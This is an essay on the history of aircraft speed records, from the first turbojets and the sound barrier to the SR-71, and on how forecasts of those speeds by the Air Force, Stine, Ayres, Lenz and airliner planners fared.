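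Whittle wanted a single compressor stage to raise the pressure fourfold, although he knew of none that had achieved more than two and a half times. He assumed 80% efficiency, but most engineers thought he would be lucky to get 65%. The engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and repeatedly accelerated out of control. Whittle recalled that people nearby ran away. The compressor performed far below expectations, and Power Jets did not have a satisfactory combustion system until October 1940.

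In Germany Hans von Ohain, a student at Göttingen, began studying jet propulsion in 1934 without knowing of Whittle's work. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936, and his first engine ran in March 1937. The Heinkel He 178 made the first flight by a jet aircraft on 27 August 1939. The flight was secret, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), so engineers elsewhere could not learn from it.

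### Constant's presumptive anomaly

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian of technology Edward Constant proposed an explanation for why engineers replaced an engine that was still improving. Engineers usually look for a new design after the old one has failed in use. In what Constant called a "presumptive anomaly", the old technology still works, but scientific theory gives engineers reason to expect that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different technology would do much better.

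Constant argued that aerodynamics gave both reasons for the turbojet. Streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, where propellers would lose efficiency, and the same theory suggested that compressors and turbines could be much better.

NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), a history of its engine laboratory in Cleveland, disputes this. It finds little evidence that the propeller-tip problem influenced Whittle or von Ohain. Both wanted a simple engine suited to flight, and neither came from the engine industry, which had grown out of car making. Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, wrote in 1933 that he expected no radical change in aircraft engines, and that any radically different engine would probably appear in cars first.

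Perry's account supports Constant more strongly. Whittle was certain that the turbojet would become the only sensible engine as speeds rose. Heinkel paid for von Ohain's work because he thought piston engines could not provide the speeds that new airframes allowed. Herbert Wagner, head of airframe development at Junkers, started a separate turbine project for the same reason. Constant's idea therefore seems to explain the German sponsors better than it explains the inventors.

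A presumptive anomaly is useful to a forecaster because it can appear before growth in the record slows. By 1935 an engineer could explain why propellers would fail near the speed of sound. It was harder to judge whether anyone could make a turbine light enough to fly.

### The 1940 gas turbine committee

In 1938 a US Navy officer, Warren Noble, sent home an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines. According to *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950), the Navy then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the engines for ships. After almost two years, the Academy's committee recommended that the Navy build and test a turbine that could run at 1,500 °F (816 °C). The committee judged gas turbines hardly feasible for aircraft because they would weigh too much.

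The turbines of the time supported that view. Large industrial turbines weighed about 13 lb per horsepower (McCutcheon, 2023, *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*). At that ratio, a 2,000 hp engine would weigh 26,000 lb (11.8 tonnes), more than a fully loaded DC-3 airliner. The best air-cooled piston engines weighed roughly a tenth as much per horsepower.

In 1920, British researchers had similarly estimated that an aircraft turbine would weigh at least 5 lb per horsepower, twice as much as the piston engines of the day. According to Perry, they went wrong by extrapolating from industrial turbines without allowing for lighter construction or a shorter working life. A power station needs a turbine that runs for years, but an aircraft engine could be useful even if it lasted only 500 hours, the life that Simpson and Sawyer give. Its designer could therefore use thinner parts and load them more heavily.

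Whittle wanted his first design to produce more than 3,000 hp from a turbine wheel only about 16½ inches (42 cm) across. A turbojet also saves the weight of a propeller and gearbox, which an estimate based on shaft horsepower leaves out.

In August 1940 the American aircraft designer Jack Northrop offered the Navy a gas turbine to drive a propeller. He estimated that it would weigh 2,500 lb and produce 2,000 hp, or 1.25 lb per horsepower without the gearing, and guaranteed no more than 2 lb per horsepower. His engine did not run until December 1944 and never flew, so it came too late to usefully prove the committee wrong. But his estimate shows that an engineer could reach a very different answer from the committee's in the same year without knowing the European secrets.

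At the early Meteor's top speed of 410 mph (660 km/h), the Welland's 1,600 lb of thrust was equivalent to about 1,750 hp. The engine therefore weighed about half a pound per horsepower, though its thrust in flight would have been somewhat less than on the ground.

The committee had mistaken a design limit of industrial turbines for a limit of all turbines. More study of existing machines would not have corrected the mistake. Whittle's engine, which first ran in 1937, was better evidence of what turbines could do, and Power Jets had spent only about $30,000 by then, according to Perry.

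### The drag rise and the "sound barrier"

Once aircraft had jet engines, aerodynamics limited their speed. Messerschmitt designed the Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, for a maximum of 582 mph (937 km/h) at sea level because its engineers expected severe trouble above that speed.

Shock waves form over the wing before the aircraft itself reaches Mach 1, as they do on propeller blades, and the flow behind them can break away from the surface. Making the shock waves also takes energy, which adds drag. The drag coefficient may rise to more than ten times its low-speed value. It peaks near Mach 1 and starts to fall above about Mach 1.2.

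Pilots also lost control. As shock waves form, the centre of lift moves backwards, which pushes the nose down, and the controls can shake or stop working. Some fast aircraft of the Second World War could not recover from dives.

The phrase "sound barrier" goes back to W. F. Hilton, a British aerodynamicist. Anderson writes that in 1935 Hilton showed a reporter a graph of wing drag and compared its steep rise to a barrier against higher speed. Newspapers then described the speed of sound as a wall. Aerodynamicists knew that objects could exceed Mach 1, because bullets and artillery shells already did, but they doubted whether an aircraft could have enough thrust to do so and remain controllable.

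Theory was of little help near the speed of sound. The standard correction for fast subsonic flow multiplies the pressures on a wing by 1/√(1 − *M*²), where *M* is the Mach number. The factor is 1.7 at Mach 0.8, 3.2 at Mach 0.95 and infinite at Mach 1. The real forces remain finite, so the approximation fails there. Wind tunnels could not supply the missing data near Mach 1 either, because shock waves from the model choked the flow.

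According to Time's account of George Lewis's 1936 demonstration, an aircraft's only chance of passing his 575 mph limit was a mechanism that changed the shape of its wing and propeller in flight. Lewis was right that aircraft needed a different shape, but a fixed wing with a better shape was enough.

Opinions still differed after the war. The British government decided against crewed supersonic experiments because of the danger to pilots, while NACA wrote in its annual report for 1946 that jet power brought supersonic flight "within reach".

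### How aircraft passed Mach 1

Sweeping the wings back delays the drag rise. The shock waves depend mainly on the component of the airflow perpendicular to the wing's leading edge, which has a Mach number of *M* cos Λ for flight Mach number *M* and sweep angle Λ. At Mach 0.9, a wing swept by 35° behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.74.

The German physicist Adolf Busemann presented the idea at a conference in Rome in 1935. That evening his host, General Crocco, sketched a swept-wing aircraft on the back of the dinner programme. Perry reports that almost everyone else present soon forgot the discussion, including Theodore von Kármán, who later reproached himself for it. This was understandable, because no engine in 1935 could make an aircraft fast enough for sweep to matter. Messerschmitt later tested the idea in wind tunnels, and by 1942 was designing aircraft with wings swept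 by 20 to 35 degrees.

Thin wings also help, as thin propeller blades do. In supersonic flow, the wave drag of a simple wing rises with the square of the ratio of its thickness to its front-to-back width. Halving that ratio cuts the wave drag to a quarter but leaves less room for fuel, wheels and structure.

The all-moving tail helps the pilot keep control when shock waves form. A normal elevator is a hinged flap at the back of the tailplane, and at low speed moving it changes the pressure over the whole tail. Once a shock wave stands in front of the flap, the flap can no longer influence the air ahead of the shock. Tilting the entire tailplane keeps the tail effective.

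The Bell X-1, an American rocket plane, had thin, straight wings and an adjustable tailplane. Early in October 1947 Chuck Yeager found that the elevator stopped working at Mach 0.94. On 14 October he controlled the aircraft by adjusting the whole tailplane and reached Mach 1.06, about 1,127 km/h, at roughly 13 km. The flight could not replace the official record, then 1,047 km/h, because a bomber had carried the X-1 into the air, but it showed that a pilot could pass Mach 1 and keep control.

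Rocket engines had enough thrust to overcome high drag, but jet fighters needed a more efficient shape. In 1952 Richard Whitcomb of NACA found part of the solution, the area rule. Near Mach 1, wave drag depends on how smoothly the aircraft's total cross-sectional area changes from nose to tail. The wings add to that area, so narrowing the fuselage where they join it reduces the drag.

Convair's first F-102 fighters could not pass Mach 1 in level flight. The company narrowed the aircraft's waist and made other changes, and the new version passed Mach 1 in level flight in December 1954. Convair later developed the F-102 into the F-106, which held the speed record from 1959.

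### The record from the Meteor to the Delta 2

The Meteor's record of 976 km/h, set in November 1945, was already about Mach 0.8, and the record soon came close to the speed of sound. An improved Meteor reached 991 km/h in 1946, and the Douglas Skystreak reached 1,047 km/h in August 1947. A swept-wing F-86 Sabre raised the record to 1,080 km/h in 1948. That record stood for over four years until another Sabre beat it.

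In 1953 the record rose five times between July and October, as British and American pilots competed. Neville Duke flew a Hawker Hunter at 1,171 km/h off the south coast of England in September. Mike Lithgow took a Supermarine Swift to Libya and flew slightly faster. The Americans used a course at the Salton Sea in California, where Frank Everest reached 1,215 km/h in a prototype F-100 Super Sabre.

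The hot places were chosen deliberately. Sound travels 3.4% faster at 35 °C than at 15 °C, so an aircraft limited to a certain Mach number flies 3.4% faster in the warmer air. Everest beat Duke by only 3.8%, and a 20 °C difference between their courses would explain nearly all of that gain.

Horace Hanes set the first supersonic record in August 1955, flying an F-100C at 1,323 km/h at high altitude. On 10 March 1956 Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2 at about 38,000 feet (11.6 km) and averaged 1,822 km/h, or Mach 1.7. Fairey had built the aircraft purely for research, with a thin triangular wing swept by about 60 degrees. At that sweep, the airflow at right angles to the leading edge was only about Mach 0.86.

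### How large the 1956 jump was

AI Impacts calculated that the gain from Twiss's flight equaled 19 years of progress at the previous rate. The flight raised the record by 310 mph, from 822 to 1,132 mph, whereas the record had previously risen by an average of 16 mph (26 km/h) a year since 1903. The speeds came from a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts had not checked, but for these two flights they agree with the FAI's figures.

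The figure of 19 years assumes that past progress followed a straight line. If that line starts at the Meteor's record in 1945, the earlier gain was 22 mph a year and the jump shrinks to about 14 years. Assuming constant percentage growth since 1906, about 7% a year, reduces it to four or five years. The flight was an unusually large step on any of these measures, but its size in years depends as much on the chosen trend as on the aircraft.

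AI Impacts gives an average gain of 129 mph a year for the period up to 1965, but that period starts with Hanes's record and so includes the jump to Twiss's. From Twiss's flight to 1965, the record gained about 103 mph (165 km/h) a year, still more than six times the old rate. A forecaster who extended the straight line for 1903–1955 to 1965 would have expected a record of about 980 mph (1,575 km/h), less than half the actual 2,070 mph (3,332 km/h).

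Hanes and Twiss both flew high, so the move to high altitude strictly explains none of the difference between their records. But the F-100C gained little from thin air because its drag held it to Mach 1.25. It is fairer to compare Twiss's speed with Everest's low-level record of October 1953, which Twiss beat by 607 km/h.

Nobody set a low-level record in the Delta 2, but a later aircraft gives a rough upper limit for its speed near the ground. In August 1961 a US Navy F4H Phantom flew the 3 km course at low level at 1,453 km/h. Three months later another Phantom set the absolute record of 2,585 km/h at high altitude. If the Delta 2 could not have beaten the Phantom near the ground, better aircraft account for at most 238 km/h of the 607 km/h increase, and altitude accounts for at least 369 km/h, or about 60%.

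Moving the record course to high altitude would have helped little ten years earlier. An aircraft limited to Mach 0.9 flies at about 1,100 km/h in air at 15 °C but only 956 km/h in the cold air above 11 km. High altitude began to favour record pilots only after aircraft could pass Mach 1.

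## 1953 to 1969: forecasts that speed would keep rising

In September 1956, six months after Peter Twiss's record in the Fairey Delta 2, the American test pilot Milburn Apt flew the X-2, an air-launched rocket plane, at Mach 3.2. He lost control in a turn and died. Pilots had first passed Mach 2 only three years earlier. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* reports that the top speed of new American fighters rose by a full Mach number in those three years. The US Air Force had just ordered the X-15, which was to exceed Mach 6, and Republic Aviation was testing the engine of a fighter meant to reach Mach 3.7.

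If fighters had kept gaining one Mach number every three years from Mach 2 in 1956, they would have reached Mach 8.7 in 1976 and Mach 16.7 in 2000. Most published forecasts of the next dozen years also predicted large gains. Few concerned the absolute speed record, so one has to infer what each implied for it.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

In 1953 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles in history and extended the curve. The main account of this work is "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a May 1961 essay by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. Part of the essay reappeared as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

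Stine's list begins with a runner at 10 mph and a horse at 30 mph. Trains rose from 10 mph in 1830 to a claimed 128 mph (206 km/h) in 1905. Aeroplanes started at 30 mph in 1903 and reached 500 mph in the late 1930s, Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952 (the correct year is 1953). The speed of each kind of vehicle rose quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, but a faster kind always followed, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.

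According to Stine, Air Force officers used the curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, late in 1957. They expected escape velocity, the roughly 40,000 km/h needed to leave the Earth for good, to follow shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

This forecast would be remarkable if the office made it in 1953, but Stine published his account more than three years after Sputnik. He worked closely with a former head of the office, so he was well placed to know but had some reason to be generous to it. The office drew the curve to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. A copy of the curve dated 1953 would be much better evidence.

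Stine took the extrapolation further. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper, but his plot of speeds curved upwards. The top speed grew by about 4% a year between 1905 and 1947, and by about 26% a year between 1947 and the first crewed orbit in 1961. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he thought even that might be too cautious.

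A curve can reach infinity at a finite date if it has the form

*v* = *C*/(*T* − *t*)ⁿ,

where *t* is the year, *T* is the year in which the curve becomes vertical, and *C* and *n* are constants. Three data points are enough to fix it. With 128 mph in 1905, about 700 mph in 1947 and 17,500 mph in 1961, *T* comes out as 1962, the year after Stine's essay. One can move *T* to 1982 and keep the last two speeds by setting *n* to 6.3, but the curve then gives 5 mph for 1905, about walking pace. The date of infinite speed depends almost entirely on how one chooses to draw the line.

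Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would build such a vehicle. He assumed the curve would keep rising and concluded that a major scientific breakthrough had to be close.

Recent experience favoured bold forecasts. The introduction to the reprinted essay recalls that I. M. Levitt, director of the Fels Planetarium, predicted shortly after Sputnik that a crewed rocket would reach space by 1968 and the Moon in about 2000. Stine seemed optimistic when he predicted that the first person would orbit the Earth in 1967, but Yuri Gagarin did so in April 1961. In January 1960, *Look* magazine made a far more accurate forecast by pooling the opinions of informed people. It predicted a person in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. By then the United States was funding a crewed capsule and a large rocket, so the experts had actual programmes to judge.

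### Whether spacecraft count

The 1953 curve was roughly right about orbital flight if spacecraft count as vehicles, and the general expectation of flights to the Moon also came true. For aircraft alone, the curve was badly wrong by 1957. When Sputnik went up that year, the absolute speed record was still Twiss's 1,822 km/h, about a fifteenth of orbital speed. Read more generously, the curve implied only that aircraft would keep getting faster at an increasing rate. That was a fair description until the YF-12A's record of 1965, but no longer by 1968, fifteen years after the office drew the curve.

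In 1961 Stine wrote that aeroplane speeds had begun to flatten out after Mach 2 and that ballistic vehicles were taking over. He was too early about the flattening, since the absolute record rose another 44% after his essay. But he was right that aeroplane speeds would level off while the fastest vehicles kept getting faster.

The same rule for which vehicles count must also apply to the whole curve. All the earlier speeds on Stine's list came from vehicles with people on board, whereas Sputnik and Luna 1 carried nobody. Counting uncrewed objects would also put the German V-2 missile on the curve, which flew at more than 5,000 km/h in the 1940s. If only crewed vehicles count, orbital flight came in April 1961, three and a half years later than the officers predicted. Their error is still half the size of Levitt's, even though Levitt made his forecast after Sputnik.

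Including spacecraft postpones the curve's failure by only a few years, until after 1970. The crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in May 1969 at 39,897 km/h, and by 1982 no crew had flown faster. A curve through Stine's speeds for 1947 and 1961 that becomes vertical in 1982 gives 75 million km/h for 1976, about 7% of the speed of light, and gives no speed for 2000.

In *STINE* (1997), the science fiction writer Damien Broderick dismissed Stine's trends as "idle curves" that join quite different histories. This is a little harsh on the speed curve, because joining different technologies allowed the Air Force office to anticipate rockets, which somebody who studied only aeroplanes would have missed. The weakness was assuming that another technology would be ready when rockets levelled off too. Stine never conceded the point. When Broderick asked him about his old forecasts, he replied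 that science fiction was still too conservative (Broderick, 1996, *Re: PREDICTION*).

### Envelope curves

In the 1960s the American physicist Robert Ayres developed a more careful version of the same reasoning. *Net Technical Assessment* (Hawxhurst, 1974), a study for the US Defense Department, explains the method. The forecaster chooses a capability, such as the strength of aircraft materials for a given weight, and plots a separate curve for each technology, in this case wood, steel, aluminium and composites. Each curve rises and then levels off. The forecaster then draws an envelope curve, a trend along the best performance of the successive technologies, and extends it.

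One can extend an envelope curve without knowing which invention will come next. But Ayres insisted on respecting true physical limits, such as the speed of light, which would have ruled out Stine's infinite speeds. Hawxhurst also warns against the opposite mistake of treating the limit of one technology as the limit of all. For example, the energy in a pound of chemical explosive does not limit the power of bombs in general, because nuclear weapons do not depend on chemical reactions.

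This is good advice, and it would have helped in the 1930s. In 1937 H. E. Wimperis was right about how fast piston-engined aircraft could fly, but extending an envelope curve would have given a closer forecast of speeds over the next twenty years.

The method depends on a successor arriving at about the time the current technology levels off. Engineers must be able to find one, and somebody must want to pay for it. A long run of past successors is evidence that both conditions held before, but it is weaker evidence that they will hold for the next one if it costs far more or serves fewer customers.

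Hawxhurst gives an example of an envelope curve that failed for this reason. Physicists had built successively more powerful kinds of particle accelerator, and the trend pointed to about a trillion electronvolts in the early 1970s. They did not reach that level then because the machines had become too expensive. But physicists still wanted higher energies, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva passed that level in 2009, more than thirty years later than the trend had indicated.

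Ayres's chart of the power of bombs includes a Soviet bomb of about 60 megatons and marks an "effective limit of utility". Hawxhurst concluded that explosive power was a poor quantity to forecast, because military planners care about the effect a weapon has for its weight. The same objection applies to speed, because top speed matters to air forces and passengers only as far as it helps them reach targets or arrive sooner.

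### Airliners that follow fighters

Ralph Lenz studied forecasting methods for his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959). In a 1962 report for the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division, he forecast the speed of transport aircraft from the speed of combat aircraft. Air forces pay for new engines and airframe shapes first, and airlines adopt them once they are cheaper and more reliable. Hawxhurst reproduces a chart, credited to Ayres, that extends the speed trends of both combat and transport aircraft to 2000.

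The record table provides an example of such a forecast. The Gloster Meteor passed 900 km/h in 1945, and thirteen years later, in 1958, the Boeing 707 began to carry passengers at about that speed. With the same delay, an airliner should have matched the F-104A's 2,260 km/h in 1971 and the E-166's 2,681 km/h in 1975. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, entered service in January 1976 with a cruising speed of about 2,150 km/h. The forecast for 1971 was fairly close, about five years early, but no airliner reached the speed forecast for 1975.

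With a thirteen-year delay, a forecaster in 1962 could use existing aircraft to forecast only as far as 1975. A forecast for 2000 required guessing how fast combat aircraft would be in 1987.

In a 1968 report on a hypersonic test vehicle, the American aerospace company LTV forecast that by the late 1980s airliners would cruise at Mach 3 to 4 and fighters and bombers at Mach 5 to 8, while research aircraft would reach Mach 12 to 16. *We were supposed to go this fast* (2011), a blog post that describes the forecast, notes that all three kinds of aircraft slowed down instead. That is true of new designs, although Concorde and the SR-71 were still flying in the late 1980s. High forecasts also strengthened the case for building a hypersonic test vehicle, much as the 1953 curve had for a space programme.

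Popular forecasts were higher still. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay from the 1960s, described ballistic rockets that would carry passengers anywhere on Earth within 40 minutes by 2000. The farthest destination is about 20,000 km away, so the rocket would have to average 30,000 km/h, slightly more than orbital speed. Broderick quotes a 1973 forecast by the futurist F. M. Esfandiary that hypersonic planes would do the same in the late 1980s.

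The table below shows what these forecasts implied for 1976 and 2000. Most of the figures are calculated from the assumptions above, because the forecasters gave speeds for other dates or gave no dates. The LTV figures assume steady percentage growth from the 1965 record to the range of speeds the company forecast for military aircraft in 1988.

| Forecast | Implied for 1976 | Implied for 2000 | Outcome |
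|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter trend of 1953–56, extended | Mach 8.7 | Mach 16.7 | Record of Mach 3.3 in 1976, unbeaten in 2000 |
| Stine's version of the Air Force curve, 1961 | 75 million km/h | No value after 1982 | Fastest crew by 1982: 39,897 km/h |
| Lenz's method, 1962, with a 13-year delay | Airliner at about 2,700 km/h | Depends on the fighters of 1987 | Concorde at about 2,150 km/h |
| LTV, 1968, military aircraft | Mach 4 to 5 | Mach 6 to 13 | Record of Mach 3.3 in 1976, unbeaten in 2000 |
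| Passenger rockets in Time | None given | About 30,000 km/h | None in service |

All the forecasts were too high, except for Lenz's missing value. LTV's forecast for 1976 was the closest for aircraft that could hold the absolute record, partly because the company made it only eight years ahead.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, the best-known forecasting book of the period. It lists one hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes examples such as satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. Forecasts of this kind give no level of performance, so one cannot derive a speed for 1976 or 2000 from them, but they do show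 which technologies well-informed people expected to keep advancing.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% to be accurate. Muehlhauser considers whether Kahn and Wiener meant to be so confident. They followed the list with a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or chances of roughly 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given each innovation on the first list a chance above 83%.

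*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while those in other fields were much less accurate. A forecaster who assumed in 1967 that every rapidly improving technology would keep improving rapidly would have done well with computers but badly with aircraft.

Elsewhere in the book Kahn and Wiener were more cautious. They called a projection of current trends "surprise-free" and pointed out that it could be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. They thought at least one major turning point was likely over several decades.

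### Sales of supersonic airliners

Forecasts of airliner sales bear more directly on whether anyone would pay for speed. Around 1960 G. Romberg of the Boeing Airplane Company expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. In May 1967 British and French industry officials forecast a market for 350 Concordes by 1980, according to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015). They warned that sales could be up to 40% lower if sonic booms kept the aircraft from flying supersonically over land, which would still have left at least 210.

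By June 1976 the manufacturers had sold nine Concordes, five to British Airways and four to Air France, the industry minister Gerald Kaufman told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). The programme then covered only 16 aircraft. The officials had correctly identified the sonic boom as a risk, but by their own estimate it explains at most 140 of the shortfall of 341 sales.

The United States planned a larger and faster airliner, the SST. The government was to lend $1.3 billion for two prototypes and recover the money through a royalty on each aircraft sold. William Magruder, who managed the programme, said the loan would be repaid by the 300th sale and 500 sales would bring the government a profit of $1 billion. That works out at a royalty of about $4.3 million on each of the first 300 aircraft and $5 million on each of the next 200. The sales figures show how many aircraft Boeing had to sell for the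 plan to work, but not whether airlines would buy that many.

Congress ended the SST programme in 1971, but expectations remained high. In December 1972 Grayden Paul, a Lockheed planner, foresaw demand for long-range Mach 4 airliners, according to *Horizon* (1972). In the early 1970s *Aerospace*, the magazine of the American industry's trade association, described a possible hydrogen-fuelled airliner three times as fast as Concorde.

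Around 1980 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft* that the world's airlines might have room for 300 to 500 advanced supersonic airliners. It started from the 2,000 to 2,200 subsonic jets that long-range travel would otherwise need by 2010, and accounted for the sonic boom by assuming supersonic flight only on long routes over water. The estimate was still many times larger than Concorde's sales. A count of suitable routes gives only an upper limit on the market, because the number of aircraft that airlines buy also depends on the price and fuel costs.

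### The doubters

Some senators doubted these forecasts. William Proxmire argued that if the government's loan for the SST was so profitable, Boeing should be able to borrow from a bank. A bank loan would have been a good test of the sales forecast, because the bank would have lost its own money if the forecast was wrong. Gaylord Nelson doubted that airlines would buy many of the aircraft or could operate them at a profit. They made these arguments throughout the 1960s with little effect, and in 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 to fund the programme.

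Their doubts were more common than the vote suggests. Mel Horwitch, who studied Concorde's influence on the American programme, found scepticism at the highest levels of government and in parts of the industry. Supporters could always answer that the British and French were building Concorde and that the United States would lose its lead without an aircraft of its own. A forecast based only on the economics would therefore have underestimated how long governments would keep funding the programmes.

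President Kennedy gave a broader reason for doubt in March 1961, when he decided against a fleet of B-70s, planned Mach 3 bombers. He said that America's coming missiles made the bomber "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable" as a full weapons system. Two months later, Stine's essay treated the ballistic missile as the successor to the aeroplane that would keep the speed curve rising. Kennedy and Stine agreed that missiles were faster, but Kennedy also saw that they could do the bomber's job. A successor that continues the trend on an envelope curve can also remove the reason to make the older technology any faster.

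Kennedy and the two senators were judging particular aircraft, not forecasting that the absolute speed record would stop rising. A forecast from the 1950s or 1960s that gives a speed and a date for the halt is hard to find, apart from Stine's premature remark about Mach 2. Anyone who had concluded from the B-70 in 1961 that the record would stop rising would at first have been wrong, because Lockheed was already secretly developing the aircraft family that would set the records of 1965 and 1976.

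## 1957 to 1976: heat and the record of 3,529 km/h

Once fighters could fly at twice the speed of sound, heat became the main obstacle to flying faster. At Mach 2, air that stops against an aircraft's nose warms to about 117 °C. At Mach 3 it reaches 334 °C, too hot for an aluminium airframe, for rubber seals and for the jet engines of the 1950s.

Between 1958 and 1962 the record rose by 19%, from Walter Irwin's 2,260 km/h in a Lockheed F-104A to Georgi Mosolov's 2,681 km/h in the Soviet E-166. On 1 May 1965 Robert Stephens raised it by 24%, flying a Lockheed YF-12A at 3,331.5 km/h. Lockheed had built the YF-12A mostly of titanium and given it engines that could run continuously in very hot air. The closely related SR-71 added the last 6% in 1976.

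### Stagnation temperature

Air meets the aircraft at the flight speed *v*. Where the air comes to rest relative to the aircraft, its kinetic energy turns into heat, and the temperature it reaches is called the stagnation temperature. A kilogram of air has *v*²/2 joules of kinetic energy and needs about 1,005 joules to warm by one degree, so it warms by *v*²/2,010 degrees. At the 1976 record speed of 980 m/s, the air warms by 478 degrees.

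In terms of the Mach number *M*, the stagnation temperature is

*T*₀ = *T*(1 + 0.2*M*²),

where *T* is the absolute temperature of the outside air. The table uses 217 K (−56 °C), the standard temperature of the lower stratosphere. The J58 in the last column is the engine of the YF-12A and the SR-71.

| Mach number | Speed (km/h) | Stagnation temperature | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,126 | 117 °C | Common aluminium alloys weaken in long use above about 130 °C |
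| 2.5 | 2,658 | 215 °C | Too hot for an ordinary aluminium airframe and most rubber seals |
| 3 | 3,189 | 334 °C | SR-71 fuel-tank sealant works up to about 316 °C |
| 3.32 | 3,529 | 422 °C | J58 limit for air entering the compressor: 427 °C |
| 4 | 4,252 | 638 °C | Titanium alloys lose their useful strength at roughly 400 to 550 °C |
| 5 | 5,315 | 1,030 °C | J58 limit for gas entering the turbine: 1,093 °C |

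The formula uses a constant heat capacity for air. Heat capacity rises as the air gets hotter, so the true temperature is about 10 degrees lower than the formula gives at Mach 3.32 and about 75 degrees lower at Mach 5.

The same formula gives air temperatures of 140 °C for the F-104A's record flight, 220 °C for the E-166's and 370 °C for the YF-12A's. Because heating increases with the square of speed, an aircraft 10% faster than the SR-71 would have to withstand 523 °C, about 100 degrees more.

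Metal takes time to heat up, so a fighter can fly for a few minutes at a speed it could not sustain for an hour. Lockheed's customer wanted an aircraft that could sustain that speed.

### The Blackbirds

The customer was the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which needed a successor to the U-2, a slow, high-flying spy plane that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach. Kelly Johnson, who had also designed the F-104, ran Lockheed's secret projects division, the Skunk Works. In *Development of the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird*, Johnson (1981) recalls making a series of proposals for Mach 3 aircraft between April 1958 and September 1959.

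Several of them combined turbojets for take-off with ramjets for cruising. Merlin (2009) reports in *Design and Development of the Blackbird* that the Skunk Works engineers judged ramjets too immature for long flights. Lockheed's rival Convair first proposed a bomber-launched ramjet aircraft that would cruise at Mach 4.25. According to Johnson, the ramjet Convair wanted to use had flown for no more than seven hours in total. Convair then switched to two J58 turbojets and a top cruising speed of about Mach 3.25. When the CIA picked Lockheed's A-12 in August 1959, it was therefore choosing between two aircraft with the same engine and almost the same speed.

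The A-12 first flew in April 1962. Lockheed developed it into the YF-12A interceptor and the SR-71. All three aircraft, known as Blackbirds, use the same engines and air inlets.

Stephens's 1965 record was about Mach 3.14. One week later a CIA A-12 reached Mach 3.29, or 2,171 mph (3,494 km/h), according to *Blackbird Facts* (Merlin 2013). The flight was unofficial, and the A-12 stayed secret until 1982, but its speed was within 1% of the record that Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set eleven years later. Most of the last rise in the official record therefore came from a decision to claim a speed that the Blackbird family had already reached.

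On the 1976 record flight, Joersz and Morgan spent far longer turning round than on either timed run. At 980 m/s, an aircraft banked at 30° flies a circle with a radius of about 170 km, so half a turn takes nine minutes. *SR-71 Propulsion System* (Law, 2013) gives the fuel consumption at cruise as 8,000 gallons an hour, or about 57 gallons (215 litres) for each 25-second run. If the outside air was at the standard temperature, air entered the engines at about 420 °C. On the same day, another SR-71 set a record for altitude in level flight of 85,069 feet (25,929 m).

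### Building for 400 °C

Johnson's engineers ruled out aluminium at once because they expected the air to exceed 800 °F (427 °C). That left stainless steel and titanium. The titanium alloy they chose was almost as strong as stainless steel at half the weight, but few people knew how to work with it.

The first batch of heat-treated parts was so brittle that a piece would shatter if it fell off a desk. A test section of wing warped when the engineers heated it to simulate flight, so they added corrugations to the skin that could deepen slightly as the metal expanded. Wing panels welded in summer failed early, while those welded in winter lasted. The engineers traced the difference to the chlorine that Burbank added to its water in summer. Cadmium from plated spanners weakened bolts so much that their heads dropped off when they got hot.

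The fuel also had to serve as a coolant, absorbing heat from the cockpit, the electronics and the engine oil before the engines burned it (Langston, 2013, *Powering out of Trouble*). The tanks had no separate lining to insulate them from the aircraft's skin, which reached about 316 °C in places. As the tanks emptied, nitrogen filled the space above the fuel so that the vapour could not explode. The engine's hydraulic system also ran on fuel, because ordinary hydraulic fluid could not withstand the heat.

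Seals were a harder problem. Steel rings replaced rubber ones in the aircraft's hydraulics, and Lockheed spent years on a sealant for the fuel tanks. Seals on the moving parts of the air inlets had to withstand 427 °C, which ruled out the soft materials that would have closed the gaps properly, so air leaked out and added drag.

NASA's *SR-71 Blackbird* gives surface temperatures of up to 427 °C for sustained flight at Mach 3. That is hotter than the stagnation temperature at that speed in standard air, so the figure probably applies to parts the engines heated from inside. Langston's figure of 316 °C is more plausible for the rest of the skin, because a hot surface also radiates heat.

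According to Johnson, cooling the crew was seven times as difficult in the Blackbird as in the X-15 rocket plane, even though the X-15 flew up to twice as fast. The X-15 was hot for only a few minutes, whereas a Blackbird pilot might spend more than eleven hours in the cockpit, refuelling in the air.

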